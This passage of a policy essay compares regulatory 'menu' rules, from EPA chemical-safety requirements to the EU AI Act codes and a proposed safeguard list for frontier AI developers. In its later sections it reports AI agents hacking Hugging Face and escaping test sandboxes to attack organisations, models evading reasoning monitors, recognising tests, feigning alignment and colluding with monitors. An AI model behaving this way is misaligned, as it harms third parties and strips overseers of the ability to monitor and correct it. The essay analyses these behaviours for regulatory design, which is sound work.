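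After a change of government, the EPA proposed in February 2026 to repeal the requirement. The proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, would keep only a duty to consider safer technology when designing new processes. Its main argument is about cost. Adopting the measures would cost plants about $169 million a year, while accidents at the affected sites cost an average of $278 million a year from 2014 to 2023. To break even, the measures would have to prevent about 60% of accident costs, or 75% if the cost of the analyses is included. The agency knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent even half.

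That objection is serious, and the 2024 rule never answered it with numbers, because the EPA judged the benefits only qualitatively. But a ten-year average is a poor guide to rare disasters. It includes nothing for a release that reaches a million people, and it omits some other kinds of damage, as the EPA acknowledges. The EPA also argues that most of the 43 refineries with hydrogen fluoride units must be managing the risk well, because six of them caused 89% of the group's accident costs. They may be, but the figure doesn't show it, because when accidents are rare and vary hugely in cost, a few sites will account for most of the total even if all of them are equally dangerous.

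The agency adds that the affected sites had only 27% of the accidents that caused harm off site. That is still nearly five times their share of regulated sites, which is less than 6%.

Both sides also cite accident trends. The EPA counts 147 reportable accidents across its programme in 2014 and 81 in 2023, and takes this as a sign that existing rules work. Accidents reported to the Chemical Safety Board, a separate federal body, rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025, according to The New Lede's *As chemical accidents surge, watchdog warns of looming safety rollbacks*. The two systems count different things over different years, so both trends may be real. We can't judge from either trend whether the 2024 requirement would work, because plants don't have to comply until 10 May 2027.

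The closest precedent for a national duty to analyse safer options is a New Jersey programme. In 2019 the EPA cited it as evidence against a national duty, because accident rates there were no lower than elsewhere. By 2022 the agency had decided that the relevant industries had too few accidents, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion, which seems right.

The repeal was still only a proposal in late September 2026, according to *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, a page by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the repeal. So the 2024 rule remains in force, but plants have good reason to wait before spending money to comply with it.

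The EPA argued for repeal partly on the grounds that replacing a chemical or redesigning a process can create new hazards that nobody notices during the analysis. This argument applies to any menu rule, because a plant that must adopt something from the top of the ranking may replace a familiar hazard with an unfamiliar one. The equivalence clause gives some protection by letting a plant keep its process and improve the alarms and procedures instead, but only if the regulator can tell whether the plant's comparison of the options is fair.

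### What each device asks of the regulator

| Device | What the regulator has to know | What its staff have to do | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Which items tend to fail for the same reason | Check which group each item belongs to | Find something that defeats every group at once |
| Weights | How much each item achieves, by type of site | Add up credits and keep the values current | Choose items that score too high, or that they would have had anyway |
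| Scrutiny tied to the choice | A rough ranking of the options | Inspect and test for as long as the rule lasts | Claim a stronger option on paper, or test where they expect to find nothing |
| Equivalence | How to measure risk reduction at a particular site | Judge individual technical claims | Make optimistic assumptions, or argue that the preferred measure is impracticable |

Categories are the cheapest of the four approaches to run and, at least for card payments, have the best evidence. Their weakness is that the regulator has to predict how things will fail. The EU's three categories still work well against stolen passwords, but within a few years criminals had shifted towards tricking payers. A regulator that uses categories therefore needs reports of actual failures and the power to redraw the categories.

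Setting weights requires the most knowledge in advance. It is worth the effort where one table covers thousands of similar cases, as with office buildings, and where someone can measure the result. With a few dozen very different firms and a harm that has never happened, the weights would be mostly guesswork, and a precise-looking total could hide that.

A regulator can steer firms toward stronger safeguards by giving more scrutiny to firms that choose weaker ones. This only requires the regulator to rank the safeguards. It can still work if the ranking contains a mistake, because a firm with a good reason to use a low-ranked safeguard can keep it. However, it shifts the burden from the people who write the rule to the people who inspect firms. If the agency later loses its inspectors, firms can choose weaker safeguards without facing extra scrutiny, even though the rule hasn't changed.

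Equivalence claims take the most expertise per case to review, though not necessarily a large staff. The 662 chemical sites would each adopt a measure every five years, or about 132 a year. If every site claimed equivalence and each claim took an engineer two weeks to review, six engineers could handle the work, a small expense next to the $169 million a year that the measures would cost industry. Hiring engineers who understand a refinery well enough to challenge its owners would be harder. California avoids this problem for pools by having an approved laboratory test each new device once for everyone. That wouldn't work for measures that depend on the site, but a regulator could still publish the method of comparison and the failure rates to assume, so that a plant can't choose figures that make its alarm look as effective as a wall.

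## How much choice do current AI rules leave to developers?

Rules for AI developers range from naming the exact safeguard to leaving the choice almost entirely open, and the European Union's AI Act does some of both. The Act states general duties, and independent experts appointed by the European Commission drafted two codes of practice that describe ways to meet them. Developers don't have to sign either code, but they must still meet the duties.

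### Two marks on most AI-made content

The closest thing to a menu rule in AI concerns marking content. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a machine-readable form, so that people can find out that a picture or a voice is artificial. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work across different companies' systems) "as far as this is technically feasible". By itself, Article 50 sets a general duty and does not specify the method.

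The accompanying code is much more specific. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires signatories to give most images, audio, video and text files "at least two layers of machine-readable marking". The EU's rule for investment funds also requires two tools, but fund managers choose them from a list of seven, whereas the code specifies both layers.

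The first layer is signed metadata. The system records in the file that AI made or altered the content, then signs that record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching certificate can check who signed the record and whether someone has changed it since. But the record is stored alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't include it.

The second layer is a watermark that people can't perceive. The system slightly changes the pixels, sound or word choice in a pattern that a detector can find. A good watermark survives a screenshot because the screenshot copies the pixels, but heavy editing may destroy the pattern.

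Metadata and watermarks tend to fail for different reasons, which is the aim of a category requirement. Suppose that ordinary handling strips the metadata from 60 of every 100 AI-made images and destroys the watermark in 10. If the two kinds of damage are unrelated, only six images lose both marks. Deliberate deception is harder to guard against, because someone passing off a fake can remove the metadata by taking a screenshot and then try to scramble the watermark too.

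A third technique is for a company to log its outputs or store a "fingerprint" of each one to compare with a suspect image later. The code makes this optional, and a company can't rely on it alone. A menu rule that required any two of these three techniques would allow three pairs, but the code's standard route allows only one pair.

Signatories may use a single layer in two cases. The first is a physical product that generates content in a closed setting, mainly for instruction, and has effective measures to keep that content from getting out. The second is free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, which needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. The code also exempts "very short text" from watermarking, but requires it for anything over 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. A two-sentence reply may therefore carry no mark, which is probably unavoidable because a few words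 leave little room to hide a pattern.

Under the code's equivalence clause, a signatory may also use other techniques, possibly just one, if it can prove to the authorities that they perform at least as well as Article 50 and the code require. The proof should rest on recognised tests, but none exist yet, so for now a company may use its own documented tests, which the authorities can review. The code calls for "a high level of reliability" and low error rates but gives no numbers. A company with a new kind of watermark therefore chooses the test and has to argue what counts as a pass. American chemical plants have a similar freedom when they compare an alarm with a dike.

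The compulsory layers leave less choice than they seem to. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, points out that only one technology meets the code's criteria for signed metadata: C2PA, an open standard for recording where a piece of media came from. Companies have more freedom with watermarks. They can develop their own or use someone else's, and either build it into the model or add it to the finished content.

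### A real menu, for finding the marks

The code does contain a genuine menu rule, but it covers detection. Each company's watermark generally needs its own detector, so a fact-checker with a suspicious image may have to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one of four solutions:

- a standard way of sending queries to the right detector
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use
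- a shared detector, run by a group of signatories that others can join
- another solution that makes the companies' systems work together comparably well

The drafters probably left this open because, as they acknowledge, most of the relevant standards don't exist yet. But letting companies choose from a list doesn't suit this problem well, since much of the benefit comes from companies choosing the same thing. If half of them adopt signposts and the other half a shared detector, fact-checkers still have to use both. The benefit of a pool alarm or a redemption gate depends much less on what others have chosen.

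The code goes well beyond counting layers, because signatories must also test whether the marks work. They must do this before launch and regularly afterwards, under realistic conditions. The tests must cover cases such as cropping, compression, screenshots, and printing and rescanning an image, as well as plausible deliberate attacks. However, companies run the tests themselves, and the code allows but does not require them to involve independent experts.

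The first draft put firm obligations on model developers who signed, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). Many companies build products on models that someone else developed, and a watermark in the model can cover all of those products. The final version only encourages model developers to build in marks, which fits Article 50, since it covers AI systems and not the models inside them.

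About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed the section for providers. Signing doesn't prove that a company complies with the law, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that its own measures are adequate, and the authorities in different countries will each assess them. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains that a breach of Article 50 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. So a company can choose another method, but it takes on more work and legal risk by doing so.

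It is too early to say how well the two layers work in practice. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission's AI Office oversees the code and will review it at least every two years.

### Examples for safety, a default list for security

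The EU's other code covers general-purpose AI models. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter was drafted on the assumption that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but with a warning that hundreds of models could soon pass that threshold.

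The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta, which signed the content code, is not on this list.

The chapter treats safety and security quite differently. Safety measures limit the harm a model does or helps people to do, while security measures guard against theft, leaks and unauthorised access. On safety, the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the chapter, requires "safety mitigations that are appropriate". They must also be robust enough to withstand people who try to get round them. The chapter then gives eight examples:

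- filtering and cleaning the training data
- monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out
- training the model to refuse certain requests
- releasing the model in stages, for instance to vetted users first
- giving other people tools to reduce the risks
- techniques that give quantitative guarantees about how the model will behave
- techniques for keeping groups of AI agents safe, such as ways of identifying each agent
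- other emerging methods, such as defences against a model that undermines its own safeguards

This list could be used in a rule that requires companies to choose a minimum number of safeguards, but it sets no minimum. A company may use one of these measures, seven of them, or something else entirely, as long as the result is appropriate. Companies therefore have a general duty and are free to choose how to meet it, with the listed measures as suggestions.

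The company also has a large say in what "appropriate" means, because its safeguards must keep the risk acceptable and it writes the criteria for acceptable risk. The chapter limits this freedom by requiring the company to consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. For each, the company must define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level that its current model hasn't reached. It must also add a safety margin, and if the risk isn't acceptable by its own criteria, it may not go ahead until it has fixed the problem.

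A company could still set lenient criteria and then meet them. The main protection against this is that it must explain its decisions to the AI Office. By the time it releases a model, it must normally submit a report that justifies its judgement of the risk and describes each safety measure, including how the measure meets the requirement and what its limitations are. It must test the measures under attack. It must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless it can't find any or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Together these requirements amount to a demanding suitability duty, much stricter than the one ESMA dropped from its fund guidelines.

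Developers have less freedom in choosing security measures. Each signatory names the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out, and then "will implement" the measures listed in an appendix. The appendix pairs 25 objectives with ways of achieving them. Four of the pairs show how specific they are.

| Objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy of the model | A secure internal register of all devices and places that store it |
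| Prevent access to stored copies | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys kept on a special chip |
| Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments |
| Detect suspicious activity | Software that watches for intruders on all networks and devices |

A company may depart from any of the listed measures, for instance because its computer systems are organised differently. It must then "implement alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives" and justify the substitute in its report to the AI Office. The listed measures are therefore required, but each can be replaced with an equivalent. This is stricter than the American rule on encrypting patient data, which doesn't always require a substitute.

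The test for a substitute here is looser than the one in California's pool law, which requires an unlisted device to protect at least as well as a listed one. Here the substitute only has to achieve the objective, and some objectives are as broad as "reduction of the risk of social engineering", meaning tricks that get staff to let an attacker in. Almost any training course reduces that risk a little, so a company could argue that its course meets the objective even if it works less well than the email filters on the list. Five of the 25 listed measures also contain the words "as appropriate", which leaves room for argument even when a company doesn't propose a substitute.

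Companies may phase in the measures as their models become more capable. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

The difference between the two lists is reasonable given what the drafters could know. Most of the security measures are established practice in computer security, so a company has little excuse for lacking a register of its own models. The safety examples are far less settled, and quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour are more of a research goal than a product. If the drafters had required particular safety measures in 2025, they might have chosen badly. But without such requirements, the chapter is least specific where a company may be most tempted to choose something cheap.

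The provisions on management take a third approach. Signatories must make clear who is responsible for risk, and the chapter presumes they have done so if they follow a set pattern. This pattern includes a board committee that oversees risk and a senior executive who monitors it and does not also run research or product development. A company can organise itself differently, but it must then show that it has made these responsibilities clear.

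### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". If these don't settle its concerns, it can demand documents, test a model, require a company to reduce a risk, or in serious cases ask the company to withdraw the model. It can also impose fines on the same scale as those for unmarked content. Companies can therefore choose their own safeguards unless the AI Office decides that those safeguards aren't good enough.

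Formal requests for information soon followed. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because Borak (2026) had reported on them three days earlier in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

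In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, in October the Commission asked both companies about these accidents, and it sent more questions on 6 November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe.

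Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in ECO's Portuguese news report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But she said that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. This is a serious problem for a system that relies on companies to describe and justify their own safeguards, because a company can't report a failure it hasn't noticed.

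Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. Officially, the Commission has so far only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. On 10 August, a regulation took effect on how the Commission tests models and conducts cases that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

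It is unclear whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Safety and Security chapter supports reading the Act broadly, since its signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

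The incidents also show a limit of the security list. It includes sandboxes, but for the stated purpose of stopping a model from copying itself out. A company's sandbox could do this and still let agents use an internet connection to break into someone else's computers. The broader duty to have "appropriate" safety measures could cover that gap, but nobody can be sure what "appropriate" requires until the Commission or a court applies it to a real case. This uncertainty is the usual drawback of a standard, as Kaplow describes it. The other companies would learn more about what they have to do from a decision against either company than from the eight examples.

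Such judgements require expert staff. On finishing their work in 2025, the chapter's drafters backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and urged the Commission to pay enough to attract leading specialists. If 15 companies fell under the chapter, a unit of that size would have six or seven people for each. That should be enough to question a company's choices seriously, and it is more staff per organisation than most regulators of pools, farms or hospitals could expect.

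### State laws that hold companies to their own plans

American state law gives developers even more freedom to choose. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law lists the subjects the framework must address, including how the company assesses dangerous abilities, reduces the risks it finds and protects unreleased models from theft, but it doesn't list any safeguards that a company must have.

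The law makes the company's own choice binding. If a company breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company may change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's approach more closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

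A legal duty to keep their own promises gives companies a reason to word them vaguely. A company that promises an outside security test every month breaks the law if it misses one, while a company that promises "regular testing" has much more leeway, so lawyers will generally advise the second wording. Publishing the promises gives companies a reason to be more specific, because customers, journalists and rivals can see which company has promised less, though it is unclear how many customers would leave over a vague paragraph about testing.

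Europe and California rely on different people to challenge a weak choice of safeguards. A signatory of the EU code sends a detailed report to a regulator that can demand changes, but much of that report may never become public. Anyone can read a framework published under California's rules, but the attorney general can enforce only the commitments it contains. Neither arrangement sets a minimum number of safety measures.

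## What would a required minimum look like for frontier AI developers, and would it help?

No published proposal seems to require frontier AI developers to adopt a minimum number of safeguards from a list. Lawmakers have mostly asked for other measures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills and foreign rules, finds that safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment recur across them. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that Congress require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and let the government block dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026).

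The closest proposal to a required minimum is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for each developer's safety framework and raise them over time. The standards would cover five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. For each, a developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk and at what point it must respond. The blueprint doesn't offer a list of safeguards to choose from. ARI's earlier paper, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), says federal standards could include "minimum safety measures".

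Some companies publish lists of safeguards but don't set a minimum number to use. OpenAI's framework has an appendix of "potential safeguards" for highly capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this part half marks, noting that the company doesn't explicitly commit to using any of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found Anthropic's required measures too general to measure.

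A menu rule for AI therefore has to be a worked illustration, starting from an invented list.

### Eight safeguards in four groups

Suppose a regulator publishes the list below. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The last column gives a possible "proof of effect", a test result showing that the safeguard works on the model in question.

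| Group | Safeguard | How it works | Possible proof of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model | Training-data filtering | The developer removes dangerous material before training | Experts test what the model knows about the removed subjects |
| Changes to the model | Refusal training | The developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests | Testers spend a set number of hours trying to get round it |
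| Controls on use | Input and output filters | Separate software blocks harmful requests and answers | Testers count how many of their attempts get through |
| Controls on use | Customer vetting | The developer checks who customers are before giving them risky abilities | Testers apply under false identities |
| Controls on use | Staged access | A few trusted users get the model first | Records show what those users found and what the developer changed |
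| Protection of weights | Weight security | Encryption and limits on staff access make the weights hard to steal | A hired team tries to steal a decoy file |
| Detection and response | Usage monitoring | People or software look for misuse and misbehaviour | Testers stage forbidden actions and count how many it catches |
| Detection and response | Incident procedures | A plan settles who cuts off access, fixes the fault and tells the authorities | An unannounced drill times the response |

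The evidence is best for refusal training and filters, which testers usually attack together. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looks for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement from December 2025, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. The testers could still get round every system they tested. Safeguards that take experts several hours to break will stop a casual user, but probably not a determined group.

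Staged access is feasible. In May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Cyber, a security model, as a limited preview for security professionals only, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The release doesn't show how much harm the restriction prevented. The benefit of customer vetting is also hard to measure, because nobody can easily count the attacks that rejected customers would have carried out.

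*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses data filtering and weight security. It reports wide agreement that removing problematic data can make a model safer, but the full range of risks in a dataset is poorly understood. The case for weight security is simpler, because someone who steals the weights can bypass the developer's other protections and use the model for a fraction of what it cost to train.

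Incident procedures matter most when the developer knows what counts as an incident. The FRONTIER Act, a pending American bill, would partly define this. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, explains that the bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to weights, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, and loss of control over a model, even if nobody is harmed.

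### Any three, or one from each group?

One possible rule, requiring any three of the eight safeguards, would probably change nothing at the leading companies. Developers typically layer several measures, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The cheapest three for a commercial developer are probably refusal training, a basic filter and a written incident plan. Such a developer would want the first two anyway, because customers don't like a chatbot that insults them or produces illegal material.

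The rule would also leave large gaps. Of the 56 possible sets of three safeguards, 35 omit weight security, so a developer could comply while leaving its model easy to steal. Requiring four safeguards would help only a little, since half of the 70 possible sets of four also omit it.

The alternative is to require one safeguard from each group, with proof that each one works. This allows 12 minimum sets. All of them include weight security because it is the only item in its group, which makes it an ordinary requirement. That seems right, because a company that serves its model from its own servers has no good reason to leave the weights unprotected, but it could reasonably prefer filters to customer vetting.

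A minimum that only required safeguards from certain categories would still let a developer choose refusal training, a weak filter, minimal security and an incident plan that its staff have not read. Requiring proof that the safeguards work is meant to prevent this, so a filter that testers defeat in ten minutes would not count, however well the company documents it.

Proof of effect also has a weakness, because AI models can recognise tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in real use. OpenAI also found the reverse in one case, where models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still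 tended to do better in real use.

So a test can be useful for ranking models even if it gives the wrong failure rate. It would be more reliable for a regulator to check whether a new model's safeguards do at least as well as the last model's on the same fresh test than to set a pass mark of, say, 99%. The problem is smaller for weight security, because testers attack computers and staff routines, which don't behave differently during a test unless someone has warned the staff.

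### Two developers under the same rule

The list works very differently for a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that such developers often can't monitor use, and that people with the weights can remove the model's safeguards, frequently with very little computing power.

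| Safeguard | Model on the developer's own servers | Weights available for download |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Available | Available, and probably harder to undo than refusal training |
| Refusal training | Available, though jailbreaks exist | Users can remove it |
| Input and output filters | Available | Users can switch them off |
| Customer vetting | Available | Ends once the weights are public |
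| Staged access | Available | Ends once the weights are public |
| Weight security | Prevents theft | Useful only before release |
| Usage monitoring | Available | Usually impossible |
| Incident procedures | The developer can cut off access | The developer can issue warnings but can't recall copies |

Under the "any three" rule, the second developer could comply fully on the day of release by choosing refusal training, two weeks of staged access and an incident plan. Soon afterwards, anyone could have a version that refuses nothing, the staged access would be over, and the developer could do little under its incident plan except warn people. The first developer could choose the same three safeguards and get lasting protection from at least two of them.

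Requiring one safeguard from each group creates a different problem. If controls on use and weight security have to last as long as the model is available, publishing weights becomes illegal. If they only have to exist at some point before release, the requirement is close to meaningless. Exempting developers that publish weights from those two groups would reward them for choosing the kind of release with the fewest protections. American doctors could count a menu item they were exempt from toward their required minimum, and the AI rule should at least not allow that.

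A better approach is to make the developer show how much the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks after testers have removed its refusals and switched off its filters. If it still helps little, the missing safeguards don't matter much and the developer may publish the weights. If it helps a lot, data filtering is the only safeguard on the list that might fix this, and where filtering isn't enough, the developer would have to keep the weights private.

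This would ban the download of some models. There are arguments for and against such a ban. Other developers, for example, build on downloadable weights and adapt them for their own uses. A legislature that wants a ban should debate it openly rather than create one by accident through how someone sorted eight safeguards into four groups.

### Do the groups fail for different reasons?

Sorting safeguards into groups helps only if failures tend to stay within a group. Dung and Mai (2025) examined part of this question in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They worked out which of seven conditions under which a technique might fail threaten each of seven techniques for training or designing AI systems to be safe.

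Shared failures matter here, as in the beta-factor model, because ten techniques that always fail together protect no better than one.

Three of the seven techniques are cheap to add to today's training methods. The first rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, the second uses ratings from another AI model, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

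- The model becomes far more capable, or improves in a sudden jump.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- Narrow training on something harmful, such as writing insecure code, spoils the model's behaviour more generally.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- The lessons of training carry over badly to new situations.

This supports counting all such methods as one item. Otherwise a developer could claim three safeguards for three kinds of feedback that would probably fail together. Dung and Mai cite some experimental support from Hubinger and colleagues, who found that several standard training methods, used together, could fail to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

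But the group "changes to the model" may be too coarse. Dung and Mai also consider representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. They consider it vulnerable to only two of the five conditions, early pretence and poor carry-over. They think it would combine well with AI debate, in which two models argue opposing sides before a human judge, and that the two techniques share only the problem of poor carry-over. Both change the model, so a rule that counted one item per group would give no credit for the second.

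Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. It excludes monitoring and other measures that limit harm after training, so it supports the divisions between the four groups only indirectly. Dung and Mai still think such measures are promising additions because they work so differently from the ones they analyze.

The four groups may not fail independently, though. A model that hides its aims from its trainers also has a reason to hide them from a monitor. If the monitor is a similar AI model, one trick might fool both models, or the two might collude. A model that escaped the monitor could also copy its own weights more easily. The four groups probably protect well against thieves and ordinary misuse, because a stolen password has little to do with a jailbreak. They are likely to protect less well against a capable model working against its developer.

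### What happens when a listed safeguard stops working as well?

Usage monitoring would have been an obvious choice for the list in 2025. Developers commonly have one AI model review what another does, including the reasoning it writes as it plans. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that such monitoring can catch mistakes and unauthorised actions, and trigger automatic safeguards or human review.

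In December 2026 AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that monitoring AI systems was getting harder. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about six minutes. When a model works this way, a monitor that reads written reasoning has nothing to check. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

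AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

These results exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. The researchers asked the models to escape, used a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and got the 45% figure in the weakest sandbox. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

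For a menu rule, how a safeguard's effectiveness changes over time matters more than how effective it is at any one point. A developer could install a monitor in 2025, maintain it perfectly, and find a year later that it misses three times as many escapes. The rule would give the developer the same credit in both years. California's legislature can leave its list of pool safeguards unchanged for a decade because toddlers don't get better at climbing fences every year. AI safeguards, however, can lose value because of ordinary progress. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study for OpenAI by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), found that better basic training improves a model's unwritten reasoning. Later training can increase the model's control over what it writes.

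The list therefore needs revision much more often than every three years, the cycle used for the American energy code. In May 2026 Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. Seven months later the institute had test results, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected.

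One solution is for every item to expire after a year, or when a developer has a substantially more capable model, unless new tests show that the safeguard still works. The regulator could also narrow an item instead of removing it. For example, monitoring might count only if it covers both actions and reasoning and is combined with a strong sandbox.

Under ARI's blueprint, a regulator would review its standards on a fixed cycle, using developers' research, government analysis and examiners' findings. Safety margins would not be allowed to fall below those of the previous cycle. For urgent dangers, senior officials could halt a developer's activities for 72 hours, or longer if they went to court within that time.

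A standard that only rises could discourage the most careful companies from proving that a costly new safeguard works, because the regulator may then make it compulsory. But the requirement would also apply to their rivals, which a company that already has the safeguard may welcome. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. ARI's rule also needs careful wording to let the regulator drop a useless item, but only if it requires something at least as good in its place.

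### Principles, safety cases or a list?

Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators first require developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level, rather than a list of safeguards. Regulators would watch closely how developers do this and add more specific rules as good practice becomes clear. The researchers reason that the risks are poorly understood, many safeguards are new, and developers know far more than regulators.

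They think the right level of detail varies by safeguard. Requirements to report information can already be quite specific, and security requirements should be moderately specific. Requirements on data filtering and preventing misuse should stay abstract and set an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks. They point out that work on refusals relied mostly on human ratings for years, until research suggested that changing a model's internal representations might work better. A rule that specified human ratings could have held back the newer method.

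The invented list partly avoids this problem because it states what each safeguard must do, such as refuse harmful requests, and leaves the technique open. If developers must also prove that their safeguards work, the list comes fairly close to the objectives that Schuett and colleagues want. The remaining disagreement is about what regulators can do now. Schuett and colleagues think it is much easier to judge a company's safeguards than to specify them. If so, a principle with close oversight should work. But until a regulator has people who can make that judgement, a principle leaves developers free to do what they like, while a short list at least gives the regulator something to enforce.

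*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make safety cases, which set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer has to justify a claim about the outcome, so reporting that it installed a filter isn't enough. In one example, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer would have to explain why its tests and safeguards keep the risk below that level.

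Industries such as energy and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question detailed design rules. Those rules gave companies little reason to think about the safety of the whole system. Buhl and colleagues say that neither approach is better in general. Rules are easier for outsiders to scrutinise and to enforce consistently, while safety cases suit an industry with a few rich companies, high risks and fast-changing technology. Frontier AI mostly fits that description. But they acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics think they give false assurance.

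The easiest safety case for an AI model is that it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. As models improve, that argument will no longer hold, and the developer will have to show that its safeguards are good enough. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems. A claim that the risk is one in ten million would then rest largely on judgement, and the developer may judge its own safeguards too generously.

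A required minimum could support a frontier AI developer's safety case. The developer would first have to show test results for one safeguard in each group, then argue that the whole set is enough. The regulator could send back a case that lacked security for model weights on the day it arrived, without having to settle hard questions about probability. The minimum would only screen out incomplete cases, so a developer that met it could still fail the review.

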